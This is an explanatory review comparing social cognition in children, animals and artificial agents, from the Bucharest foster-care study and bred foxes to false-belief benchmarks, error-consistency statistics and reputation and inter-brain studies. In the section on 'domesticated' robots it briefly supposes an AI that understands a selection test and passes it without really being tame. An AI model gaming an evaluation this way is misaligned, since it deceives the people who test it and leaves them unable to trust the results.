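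Upbringing matters even for children with an inherited tendency towards callousness. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adoptive families. Toddlers were more likely to show callous behaviour if their birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour, even with little or no contact between them. But the link was much weaker when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. The character of an AI with slightly wrong drives might also depend on its upbringing.

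### Children in Romanian institutions

The best evidence about upbringing comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, because it assigned children to foster families at random. Romania had placed tens of thousands of children in state institutions, where a few staff on rotating shifts looked after large groups. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah selected 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from Bucharest's institutions for young children. They placed half with foster families, which the project recruited and paid because the city had almost none, and left the other half in ordinary state care. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

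| | State care | Foster care | Own family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ at four and a half | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| Securely attached at three and a half | 18% | 49% | 65% |

Because the assignment was random, inherited differences can't easily explain the gap between the first two groups. Children who moved to a foster family before about age two generally gained the most. The team never stopped a child in state care from joining a family, and many later did, so the figures probably understate the benefits of family life.

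The children were presumably born with ordinary social drives, but without stable caregivers, many didn't form a secure attachment to anyone. Some became withdrawn, and foster care largely reversed this. Others were indiscriminately friendly and would walk off with a stranger, a habit that was harder to change. This can look like the friendliness of Williams syndrome, but it has a different cause.

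The effects extended to concern for others. At about age 12, boys the project had assigned to foster care showed fewer callous and unemotional traits than boys it had left in state care. Chevallier and colleagues also cite a link between extreme deprivation in Romanian institutions and autism-like behaviour, which their theory would predict if children need a great deal of early contact with people.

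The project supports part of Byrnes's formula, in which suitable instincts need suitable experience. We can't tell from it which part of family life made the difference, since foster parents provided affection, conversation, play and better care together. It also doesn't show that an artificial learner needs a family, because a human brain may be ready to learn certain things from a caregiver only at certain ages, and an AI need not have the same timetable.

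### Deaf children without a sign language

Unlike children raised in institutions, some deaf children have loving families and lack only a language they can perceive, because their hearing parents don't sign and they can't learn much from speech. They still communicate, using gestures of their own that researchers call home sign.

In 1998 Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four such children in the United States with four in Taiwan. The children combined gestures into sentences with a consistent order. The two groups' sentences resembled each other more than they resembled the gestures of the children's own mothers, so the children must have supplied much of the structure themselves. Their wish to communicate, a human brain and willing partners were enough to produce something like a simple language.

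It was not enough to produce everything that people normally learn through language. Home signers in Nicaragua use money and live among people who count, yet Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues found in 2011 that they don't reliably hold up the right number of fingers for quantities above three. Limited language also affects understanding of false beliefs. Nicaraguan Sign Language developed after schools first brought many deaf children together in the late 1970s, and its early users had few signs for thinking and knowing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found in 2009 that these early users still did badly on false-belief tests as adults. They improved over the next two years, as they learned more of these signs from younger people.

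These adults had friends, families and jobs, and the tests used pictures to avoid relying on language. Their case is therefore some evidence against the view that theory of mind grows out of social motivation alone. It gives some support to Heyes's view that people learn much of it from their culture, although the invented sentences show how much children can create without being taught. But the samples are very small, and a false-belief test covers only part of what people understand about each other.

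### Apes and wolves in human care

Raising an ape at home is the reverse case, in which a nonhuman animal grows up in a human culture. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee named Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their slightly older son, Donald. Gua wore clothes, used a spoon and was often quicker to obey than Donald. She never spoke, but Donald began to copy her food calls. Keith and Catherine Hayes later trained a chimpanzee named Viki for years, and she learned to say about four words.

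Chimpanzees' throats and limited vocal control make speech a poor test, so later researchers used gestures and symbols. In 1993 Tomasello and colleagues tested how well apes copied actions with unfamiliar objects. Apes raised among people and symbols did about as well as two-year-old children, and much better than apes raised by their mothers. The low imitation scores of apes in other studies may therefore be partly due to upbringing, but this study had only three apes in each group.

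These apes changed less in what they chose to communicate about. Patricia Greenfield and Sue Savage-Rumbaugh reported that about 96% of the messages from Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to use a symbol keyboard, were requests. Young children also ask for things, but they spend much more of their time pointing out what interests them. This fits Tomasello's view that humans have an unusual motive to share attention, and that an ape raised in a human home can gain new skills without gaining that motive.

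Wolves and dogs are a closer match because they are near relatives. Hanna Salomons and colleagues (2021) tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies, and gave the wolves more human company than the dogs. The dogs were still better at following a pointing hand and far more willing to approach a stranger, but the two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control. Upbringing evidently can't explain the dogs' advantage.

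The evidence on attachment is less clear. In 2005 József Topál and colleagues found that 16-week-old hand-reared wolves didn't distinguish their carer from a stranger as dog puppies did. In 2022 Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues reported that ten hand-reared wolves, aged 23 weeks, did prefer their carer. Wolves may already have had some capacity for such bonds, which domestication then strengthened.

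*Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* names two of the genes missing in people with the syndrome, GTF2I and GTF2IRD1, that researchers have linked to sociability in people generally. In 2017 Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues found that changes in and near the same two genes were associated with friendliness towards people in 18 dogs and 10 wolves. The sample is too small to settle much, but the finding suggests that fairly simple genetic changes can increase sociability in very different mammals. This sociability does not give dogs or people with Williams syndrome an expert understanding of others.

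### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment that came close to changing a drive while holding upbringing constant. He and Lyudmila Trut bred silver foxes from fur farms, choosing in each generation the small minority that showed the least fear and aggression toward people. They limited the cubs' contact with people so that training couldn't explain the results. Within a few generations some cubs were whining for attention and licking the experimenters' hands, and after several decades most did.

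Breeding foxes for tameness also seems to have improved their social skills. In 2005, Brian Hare and colleagues found that tame fox cubs followed human pointing as well as dog puppies did, and better than cubs from an ordinary farm line, though nobody had bred them for this. This may be because frightened foxes pay attention to the danger instead of the hand. If so, breeding for tameness removed an obstacle to an ability foxes already had.

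The best-known dispute is about the foxes' appearance. Belyaev and Trut reported that floppy ears, white patches and curly tails became more common as the animals grew tamer, and many biologists took this as proof that breeding for tameness brings a set of physical changes. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where breeders had been selecting for colour and manageable behaviour since the late nineteenth century and some of the supposed new traits were already present. Trut and her colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes were far less tame than theirs. Both sides accept that selection changed the foxes' behaviour, which is more relevant to the study of drives than the changes in appearance.

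The dispute affects the human self-domestication hypothesis, which holds that our ancestors went through a similar process without a breeder, as less aggressive and more cooperative individuals left more descendants. Its supporters have used the foxes to argue that our flatter faces and our social abilities could both be by-products of selection against aggression. If the physical changes in foxes didn't follow from tameness, our flatter faces are weaker evidence that humans domesticated themselves.

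In *A Marr-Inspired Framework for Raising “Good” Robots*, Hamburg, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) apply the hypothesis to machines. They suggest that selection for cooperation helped to produce complex language and culture, and that a similar emphasis might make robots both capable and well behaved. They write that a good robot is, in this sense, a domesticated one. But an AI that understood the selection test could pass it without being tame. Belyaev's foxes couldn't have known what he was looking for, so a fox that seemed friendly probably was.

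## How can artificial and human social cognition be compared?

Comparing an artificial agent with a person requires care because the agent may pass a test because it has seen it before, or fail for reasons that have little to do with how it thinks. "Human-like" can refer to behaviour, mistakes, development, internal processing or motives, so no single method covers everything, and the methods that are easiest to use generally show the least.

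### The same test for both

The best-known test of social understanding is the false-belief test. In the usual version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child then says where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who says "the basket" has kept Sally's belief separate from the facts. Children typically pass at about four, although *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) mentions evidence of an implicit understanding at 15 months.

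A correct answer is weaker evidence of theory of mind in a machine than in a child. Ying and colleagues point out that psychologists designed the test to detect a milestone in childhood, not to measure theory of mind as a whole. One review found 220 different tasks and measures for theory of mind. The story is also widely available online, so a language model has probably seen it with the answer. Even with a new story, a model might answer correctly by using its skill with language, without reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

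Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists show them events and measure how long they look, since infants look longer at what they didn't expect. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) adapts this idea so that machines and infants can take the same test. A machine watches eight short scenes in which an agent behaves consistently, for instance by always going to the same one of two objects. It then sees another scene and has to judge whether the agent's behaviour there is plausible. The tasks cover five expectations:

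- An agent takes an efficient route to its goal.
- It keeps preferring the object it has sought before.
- Another agent may prefer something else.
- An agent goes for a goal it can reach over one it can't.
- It will take an intermediate step, such as removing an obstacle, to reach its goal.

This test doesn't depend on language, but passing it doesn't show where the ability came from. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applies a statistical model with a built-in theory of mind to the tasks. An infant and such a model could give the same answers even though only the infant had to learn anything about goals.

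Other tests require an agent to act. In *SocialAI 0.1* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), an agent has to leave a room by saying "Open sesame" at the correct one of four doors. Two guides will tell it which door to use, but one lies, and a wizard knows which guide to trust. The agent has to decide to ask, ask the right character, and ignore the liar. This is closer to everyday social life than a multiple-choice question, but the score still measures only how often the agent succeeds.

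### Comparing mistakes

Suppose a person and a model each answer 100 questions about what characters in stories believe, and each gets 80 right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a statistic called Cohen's kappa to measure how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

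kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 70 questions, kappa is 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06, and they share only five mistakes. If they agree on 92, kappa is 0.24/0.32, or 0.75, and they share 16. Their scores are the same in both cases, but only in the second case are the model's mistakes mostly on questions the person also got wrong. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa in terms of copying. When two scores are equal, a kappa of 0.75 is what one would expect if the model had copied three quarters of the person's answers and worked out the rest independently.

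Researchers have mostly used this method on image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues found that artificial networks made much the same mistakes as each other, but in two of their experiments the networks' agreement with people was close to zero. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for agreement between people and later models. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, averaging 0.489. A value of 0.45 might therefore be ordinary for two people, and it is hard to interpret without a human-to-human figure from the same task.

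A low kappa may only mean that the model is better at the task. If the model in the example got 95 questions right, kappa couldn't exceed 0.35 even if the person had also missed all five of the others. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a model's kappa with people necessarily approaches zero as the model nears a perfect score. Klein and colleagues recommend questions that people get right about half the time. They also warn that the estimates are imprecise, since the margin of uncertainty spans about 0.2 even with 400 questions.

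Kappa for errors also doesn't account for which wrong answer someone gave. Li and colleagues instead compared the options that people and models chose when they watched videos from head-mounted cameras and judged what the wearer wanted, believed or would do next. Only four people supplied the human answers, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as a measure of human judgment.

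Many social questions have no correct answer, so there are no errors to compare. When Ying and colleagues asked people how supportive a remark was, the average rating was 69 out of 100, but the official label was "unsupportive". They recommend comparing the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's. A model that always gave the average human answer would not reproduce the disagreement among people.

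Two minds could make exactly the same mistakes and still work differently. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which put a list in order by different steps but always produce the same result.

### Comparing development

Researchers can save copies of an agent at intervals during training and test each copy, much as psychologists test children of different ages. Infants expect others to have goals well before they can say where Sally will look in the false-belief test. An agent that passed this test before it learned to expect goals would have developed the two abilities in the opposite order from children.

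If an agent acquired social abilities in the same order as children, this would be weaker evidence of human-like development than it seems, because some abilities may depend on others. It is hard to predict where Sally will look for her marble without understanding that she wants it, so any learner might have to understand desires before it could make such predictions. Better evidence would come from pairs of abilities that children acquire in a regular order even though neither depends on the other.

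The order in which abilities appear also depends on the test. Understanding of false beliefs appears at about 15 months or at about four years, depending on whether researchers measure where infants look or what children say. If researchers compared an agent's internal surprise with children's spoken answers, the agent could seem to develop the ability early only because its test was easier. Ages can't be compared directly either, because nobody knows how many training steps correspond to a month of childhood.

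### Raising animals and agents in the same surroundings

People and language models differ in both experience and way of learning, so it is hard to say which difference explains their behaviour. Controlled rearing removes the difference in experience. In imprinting experiments, for example, Justin Wood's laboratory raised chicks and artificial agents in matching chambers. If the chicks do better on the same test, the cause must be something like their bodies, drives or way of learning. Researchers can then change only the agent's reward and see whether it does as well as the chicks.

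A chick and an agent in the same chamber can have different experiences, because the chick feels warmth, gets tired and sleeps, while the agent receives only images. A bare chamber also offers very little to become attached to, so the two might choose the same object for different reasons.

Nobody could raise a child this way. The nearest thing is to raise another species in a human home. Researchers did this with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with human parents and children and had lessons in American Sign Language. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) reports that Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and treats this as fairly good evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

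Nim may also have lacked a reason to learn more. Kanzi, the bonobo with the symbol keyboard, used it almost entirely for requests, and an animal that mainly wants food and games doesn't need much grammar. A shared upbringing can't distinguish a missing ability from a missing motive, which is a serious problem when studying the motive.

### Comparing what happens inside

A brain scan and an artificial network's activity don't have matching parts, so researchers can't compare them point by point. Representational similarity analysis compares relationships instead. Suppose a person looks at three pictures, of a smiling face, a crying face and a cup. For each pair, researchers calculate how similar the person's brain activity was, and then do the same for the internal activity of two models. The numbers here are made up:

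| Pair of pictures | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling face, crying face | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Smiling face, cup | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Crying face, cup | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each column describes how one system arranges the pictures. Model A's column correlates almost perfectly with the person's, because both put the two faces close together and the cup further away. Model B's correlation is about −0.5. Perhaps it has grouped the smiling face with the cup because both pictures are bright. A real study would use many more pictures, since three numbers can easily correlate by chance.

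*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) points out that the method can connect brain scans, electrical recordings, behaviour and computer models. It also lists several weaknesses. For example, a scan may blur the brain's activity, and other brain areas may not have access to the pattern that researchers measure. The method also discards the overall strength of the response, which makes it a poor way to look for sympathy. Someone who is deeply upset by the crying face and someone who barely reacts could have identical columns.

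Similar columns can also result from the task alone. If Model A had learned only to sort faces from objects, it would tend to treat the two faces alike, because they require the same answer. Its column would match the person's even though it had learned nothing about happiness or grief.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) mathematically analyse a simple network with two layers of connections. The first layer turns an input into an internal pattern, and the second turns that pattern into an answer. Different pairs of layers can give the same answers. For instance, if the first layer doubles a signal, the second can halve it. With no other constraint, almost any internal arrangement can produce the same answers, and they found one in which the patterns for the different items formed the outline of an elephant.

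But if the network also keeps its connections as weak as possible, the training data alone determine the similarity between every pair of items. Two such networks that learn the same task from the same data will therefore match perfectly. Braun and colleagues also found that a network must adopt a task-specific arrangement to withstand random disturbances to its connections, so a brain and a machine might resemble each other partly because both need to be reliable.

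A better test would use pictures for which the task and the theory make different predictions. For example, researchers could use pictures of a friend and a stranger with the same pained expression, then compare the results with those of an agent that learned the same task without a social drive.

### Taking parts away

The methods so far test for resemblance. Ablation, which means removing part of a system, can show what the system relies on. In the room with the four doors, the trained agent of Kovač and colleagues succeeded 26% of the time, while an agent that acted at random almost never got out. This success wasn't evidence of social skill, because another agent, which they trained without any language input, also succeeded 26% of the time. Both had learned to pick a door at random and say the password, without using the guides.

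Kovač and colleagues then gave the agent a curiosity reward for hearing new things. In an easier version of the room with no liar, the reward raised its success rate from 25% to over 99%, but the rate fell to 24% when the liar was put back. The curiosity reward was enough to make the agent seek advice, but not to make it work out whose advice to trust.

An ablation result applies only to the system tested. In vision research, earlier work had suggested that networks need feedback connections for certain reasoning tasks, but experiments in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) suggested that the connections might not be necessary. Similarly, if one design stopped developing theory of mind when its social drive was removed, another design might still develop it without such a drive.

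It also matters when researchers remove the drive. Leaving it out from the start tests whether the agent needed it to develop an ability, while switching it off after training tests whether the agent's behaviour still depends on it. An agent that had come to value helping might keep helping long after the reward stopped, just as a child who learned to cook because she was hungry may still cook when she isn't.

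### Working out what an agent wants

Behaviour alone rarely reveals a motive. Suppose Ana works in a kitchen with Ben, who loves sending out finished dishes, and Ana always helps him do it. She might enjoy it herself, or she might do it for Ben. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, the 2025 paper by Villin and Dimitrakakis, describes the possibilities with a simple formula:

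total reward = own reward + altruism × average of the others' rewards

Suppose each dish is worth 1 to Ben and gives Ana a total reward of 0.5. Ana might get 0.5 from the dish itself and have an altruism of 0. She might instead get nothing from it and have an altruism of 0.5, or dislike the work (−0.5) and have an altruism of 1. She would behave the same way in all three cases.

Ana is then paired with Cleo, who doesn't care about the dishes. If Ana enjoys the work, she will carry on. If she was doing it for Ben, she has no reason to continue, and she will avoid it if she dislikes it. In practice, nobody knows beforehand what Ben and Cleo enjoy either, so the method estimates everyone's preferences and altruism together. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that only one level of altruism fits each agent's behaviour if every agent appears in two groups and its companions in one behave differently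 enough from its companions in the other. The proof assumes that the agents respond sensibly to each other.

In simulated games with four agents playing three at a time, the main method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same amount of behaviour from a single group, the error was 0.352. Another method depended much less on the extra groups, with an error of 0.040 with them and 0.059 without, so a single group can sometimes be enough.

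Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked each shift. They used their main method to infer what each chef enjoyed from the chefs' behaviour, then used the results to build partners with any chosen level of altruism. An older method did not separate the chefs' preferences from their spite. Making the partners built with that method more altruistic did not help the chefs and sometimes left them worse off.

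The formula leaves out much of human social life. It assumes that the agents know each other's preferences and are equally altruistic towards everyone. If Ana is fond of Ben and indifferent to Cleo, changing her partner changes both whom she is working for and how much she cares. The formula also has no term for wanting to be admired. To detect that motive, researchers would have to vary whether anyone could find out what Ana had done, and even then she might imagine an audience. Finally, Villin and Dimitrakakis could check their estimates because they had chosen the simulated agents' rewards, but researchers studying people have no known rewards to check against.

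### Knowing something and showing it

Firestone uses babies' understanding of gravity to explain the difference between competence, what a creature knows, and performance, what it does when tested. Babies drop their favourite toys, yet in experiments they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported things to fall but can't control their hands well enough to act accordingly.

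He thinks researchers should treat machines with the same care, and suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer. They can give the machine human limitations, such as blurry vision. They can also give people the machine's limitations. In one study, a network had given a meaningless pattern the seemingly bizarre label "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list. When people also had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the network more often than chance. Or researchers can give people and machines different versions of the task, each suited to the one doing it, as they do when they reward rats with water and human adults with money.

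Social tests depend heavily on bodies and senses. A sharing game with sweets means nothing to an agent that doesn't eat, and a robot without arms can't point. An agent that receives its partner's position as a number has an unfair advantage over a child who has to follow the partner's gaze.

People often perform worse than researchers assume. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", a bias that leads critics to measure machines against an inflated idea of human ability. On one of the tests Ying and colleagues checked, about supportive language, people matched the official answers only 45% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. A machine with the same score would probably have been judged socially inept.

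Comparing agents with and without a social drive makes the problem worse, because the drive can affect performance as well as competence. The agent without the drive may represent its partner's beliefs accurately but have no reason to look at the partner or respond. One remedy is to reward both agents for correct answers during the test. Another is to try to recover the partner's belief from each agent's internal activity with a simple decoder, although that activity may contain information the agent never uses.

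### Robots that seem friendly

Observers bring their own expectations to these comparisons. In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2021) had 24 people interact with a BB8, a small rolling robot from *Star Wars*. Participants could nudge it with a wand and had to decide whether two versions of the robot behaved differently. One version kept learning to make its sensor readings varied but predictable from earlier ones. The other reacted to its surroundings, but the researchers had frozen its learning.

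Participants rated the learning robot about 0.8 points warmer on a seven-point scale (p = .007), but no more or less competent. Its motivation concerned only its own movements, not people, so perceived warmth is very weak evidence of a social drive.

The learning may not have made the difference either. The learning robot could wobble and roll backwards, while the other rolled forwards and stayed mostly upright, and participants also found the learning robot livelier. Scheunemann and colleagues still favour the learning as the explanation. In their earlier pilot study, the frozen robot seemed slightly livelier but the learning robot seemed warmer, though the difference in warmth wasn't statistically significant. Warmth ratings also vary with a robot's appearance. In *Calm beats cute*, a study of companion robots, they rose more steeply than competence ratings as designs looked more human-like.

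### The controls a convincing study would need

Suppose researchers want to know whether rewarding an agent for its neighbours' welfare makes it socially human-like. They would need to train several copies of each of these agents, in the same world and for the same length of time:

- The agent with its social drive.
- The same agent without the drive, but with the same information about its neighbours. Otherwise the difference might come from knowing that a neighbour is hungry, and not from caring about it.
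- An agent that receives the same amount of extra reward at moments unrelated to its neighbours' welfare, in case any extra reward would have helped.
- An agent with a curiosity reward, in case an interest in anything unpredictable is enough.
- An agent with the social drive whose neighbours never respond to it, to separate the effect of the drive from the effect of company.

The tests would have to be new, and every agent would need the same incentive to do well. Some tests should involve unfamiliar partners, since an agent may have learned only the habits of the partners it learned with. To look for motives, researchers could change who benefits from the agent's help, make sure nobody can return the favour, and hide the agent's actions from the other participants. Anyone rating its behaviour shouldn't know which version of the agent they are watching.

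A study comparing artificial agents with people would have to give both the same tests, and include children of several ages if the claim is about development. It would also need to report how much people's results vary. Two dozen students from one university wouldn't show the full range, and an agent whose results fell outside theirs might still be typical of people elsewhere.

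## How do trained agents compare with people and mice?

Three published comparisons have some of the controls a convincing study would need, but none has all of them. In one, people played the same game as artificial agents with a built-in concern for their reputation. The other two compared mice with artificial agents, and examined the animals' brains and the agents' networks as well as their behaviour.

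### People and agents at the same river

Researchers had often used agents' behaviour in Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, as a model of human cooperation. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, nobody had checked it against human players. The study's researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, couldn't make people more or less envious in a one-hour session, but they could hide players' identities, and people tend to contribute more when others can see what they do.

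The 120 human players, aged 21.5 on average, were recruited through a university psychology department. Groups of five played 14 rounds of about two minutes each for money. In seven of the rounds, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had recently cleaned. In the other seven, the rest of the group looked alike and players saw only their own bar. Half the groups played the anonymous rounds first.

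Players had an incentive to leave the cleaning to others. A player who did little cleaning while the other four did a lot collected about 466 apples on average, compared with 372 each when all five did a lot and 110 each when all five did little.

The agents' reward combined apples with a penalty for standing out from the group:

reward = apples − α × (amount cleaned below the group average) − β × (amount cleaned above it)

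The program keeps a running score of each agent's cleaning. Each step of cleaning adds 1, and the score shrinks by 3% per step, so old cleaning soon counts for little. An agent loses α for each point its score is below the group's average, or β for each point above it. These weights varied from agent to agent, averaging about 2.71 for α and 0.18 for β. With those average weights and a group average of 10, an agent with a score of 8 loses 2 × 2.71 = 5.42, and an agent with a score of 12 loses 2 × 0.18 = 0.36.

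The researchers connect this reward with competitive altruism, the theory that people compete to look more generous than their peers. But under the formula, an agent gains nothing by cleaning more than the others, so the best it can do is match them, and if nobody cleans, nobody is penalized. This is close to the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents, except that it compares cleaning instead of points. No agent forms an opinion of another or avoids a lazy partner, and the program specifies in advance that cleaning is what counts, which the researchers list as a limitation.

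The researchers trained 120 agents on the identifiable version of the game and another 120 on the anonymous one, each for 100 million steps. In the anonymous version, the program added a lot of noise to the agents' information about who had cleaned. In the table, turn-taking is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate perfectly. Territoriality is 0 if everyone cleans the same places and 1 if no two players' patches overlap.

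| | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's points | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Turn-taking | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

All four measures moved in the same direction in people and agents, and every change was statistically significant, but the changes differed in size. Being identifiable raised the agents' earnings by 78% and the people's by 25%. Anonymous groups of people still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones, although the paper describes anonymity as destroying human cooperation. The totals for people and agents aren't comparable, because the human rounds had twice as many steps and their apples could grow back about twice as fast.

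The agreement on turn-taking is weaker than it looks. Five players who went to the river at random, each equally likely to go next, would score about 0.59 on the study's formula. Identifiable agents scored well above that, but identifiable people scored 0.62, barely above it. Groups in which one or two players did most of the work would score lower by chance, so people may have taken turns somewhat more than this comparison suggests. Turn-taking statistically accounted for 47% of the benefit of being identifiable among the agents and 29% among the people.

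The researchers think agents and people both took turns because the game made turn-taking easier to discover than territories. Their explanation gives reputation little role. Apples start to run out soon after a cleaner returns from the river, so players can easily learn to go when they see one come back. Territories are much harder to discover because five players wandering at random will almost never stay in five separate patches. People don't start by wandering at random, but experience with video games may teach them to explore the whole map, which would also make territories hard to find.

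There is some direct evidence that reputation mattered to the people. On a seven-point scale, they rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.03 for the identifiable rounds and 1.82 for the anonymous ones. But seeing who had done what could also have helped them in other ways, such as deciding whose turn it was or whom to fine, and the researchers don't claim that reputation is the only explanation.

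The effect of anonymity on the agents is close to built in. They compute their reputation penalty from information that the program scrambles in the anonymous game, so the penalty no longer reliably reflects whether they are falling behind. The study compares agents whose drive works with agents whose drive is broken, but it has none that could see everyone's cleaning clearly and had no reputation penalty. It therefore can't separate the effect of the drive from the effect of the information.

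The researchers also argue that earlier drives, such as inequity aversion and the desire for influence, wouldn't make agents sensitive to anonymity because they don't depend on who is who. Strictly speaking, this drive doesn't either, because its formula uses only the agent's own score and the group's average, which could be displayed anonymously.

An earlier version of the study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), reported the same data but made a bolder claim, that the agents accurately predicted when and where people would clean. The 2025 version presents the agents as the first model to reproduce the finding that people cooperate when they can track each other's contributions and cooperate less when they can't, and says other models may turn out to reproduce it too. The later claim fits the data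 better, because the agents got the directions of the effects right but most of their sizes wrong.

### Shared activity in two brains

Agents and animals can behave alike for different reasons, so *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), compared what happens inside them. The researchers put pairs of mice that were unfamiliar with each other in a cage, with a solid board between them for the first 10 minutes and without it for the next 20. Each mouse wore a tiny microscope that recorded neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that helps regulate social behaviour.

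The simplest way to compare two brains is to average all the neurons in each and see whether the averages rise and fall together. This can miss a lot, because some neurons may follow the encounter while others respond to digging or grooming. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for the combinations of neurons that the two mice had most in common. Each mouse gets a set of weights, one per neuron, which turns its brain activity at any moment into a single number. The calculation then chooses both sets of weights at once:

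choose weights for A and weights for B to maximise covariance(weighted activity of A, weighted activity of B)

Suppose the researchers record three neurons in each mouse. During a fight, the first two fire in mouse A, and only the third fires in mouse B. The calculation will give high weights to these three neurons and low weights to the rest, even though no neuron in A corresponds to any particular neuron in B. After finding the best pair of combinations, the calculation finds another pair at right angles to the first, and so on.

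With over a hundred neurons per mouse, some combinations will match by chance. To rule these out, Zhang and colleagues shifted one mouse's recording in time relative to the other's, which breaks any real connection between them, and repeated this 10,000 times. They kept a combination only if the real match was stronger than 97.5% of the shifted ones. The combinations that passed make up the shared neural subspace, and all other activity is unique to one mouse.

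The researchers recorded two types of neuron in separate groups of mice. In GABAergic neurons, which mostly inhibit other neurons, the two mice shared about 30% of the variation in activity. In glutamatergic neurons, which excite others and are much more common, they shared about 5%. When the board separated the mice, no combination passed the test for either type.

Matching movements do not fully explain why the mice's brain activity matched. Coordinated movement made up just 9% of the variation in their behaviour, and some of the shared activity reflected what one mouse was doing independently of the other. All the behaviour that the team measured in both animals explained only about 28% of the shared activity in GABAergic neurons.

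Shared activity in GABAergic neurons was greatest in the pairs of mice that fought most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because mice have to watch each other closely in a fight. So if two artificial agents develop a large shared subspace, we can't tell from it whether either wishes the other well.

### A chaser and an explorer

Zhang and colleagues also trained pairs of artificial agents in a simulated arena. In each pair, the explorer's goal was to visit new tiles, and the chaser's was to block the explorer by colliding with it. Each agent had its own network of 256 units and could see only part of the arena. The chasers learned to keep the explorer in view and move towards it. The two agents' networks developed shared activity, and as in the mice, mostly different units carried the shared activity and the activity unique to each agent.

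The chaser learned to seek out another agent because it received a reward for bumping into one. Because that reward depends on another agent, it counts as a social drive in the loosest sense, but it is closer to a predator's interest in prey than to a liking for company. The result doesn't show whether agents without such a reward would take an interest in each other.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained agents with a reward only for new tiles. These agents collided no more often than untrained ones and had far less shared activity. But the control removed both the reward for collisions and the agents' sight of each other, so either change could have been responsible. The team reran it with the partner visible, and again with the whole arena visible. The agents still had almost no shared combinations, so seeing another agent wasn't enough to produce shared activity when the reward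 didn't depend on what that agent did.

Nobody can yet remove just the shared part of a mouse's brain activity, but this is straightforward in an artificial network. Zhang and colleagues deleted the ten strongest shared combinations from the chaser's activity before it chose each move. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. Deleting a similar amount of randomly chosen activity had no significant effect.

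Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the components behind shared activity help to drive social interaction. The deletion does show that the chaser needed this activity, but the shared combinations also carried much of the chaser's information about the explorer's behaviour. Losing that information would impair the chase whether or not the two networks were synchronized. A guided missile and the aircraft evading it would probably share activity in this sense too, and deleting that activity would make the missile miss. To show that synchrony itself matters, researchers would have to disrupt the timing between the networks while leaving the chaser's information about the explorer intact.

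In UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, the team calls the mechanisms in brains and AI systems "remarkably similar" and suggests that it has found a principle for any intelligent system. The researchers are more careful in the paper itself, where they acknowledge that the agents don't capture everything about animal encounters and that nothing in the agents' networks corresponds to the two types of neuron. The 30% and 5% figures, the most striking result in the mice, therefore have no artificial counterpart. However, the researchers also found shared activity in three other simulated environments, with richer visual input and a mix of cooperative and competitive goals, so it doesn't depend on one game of chase.

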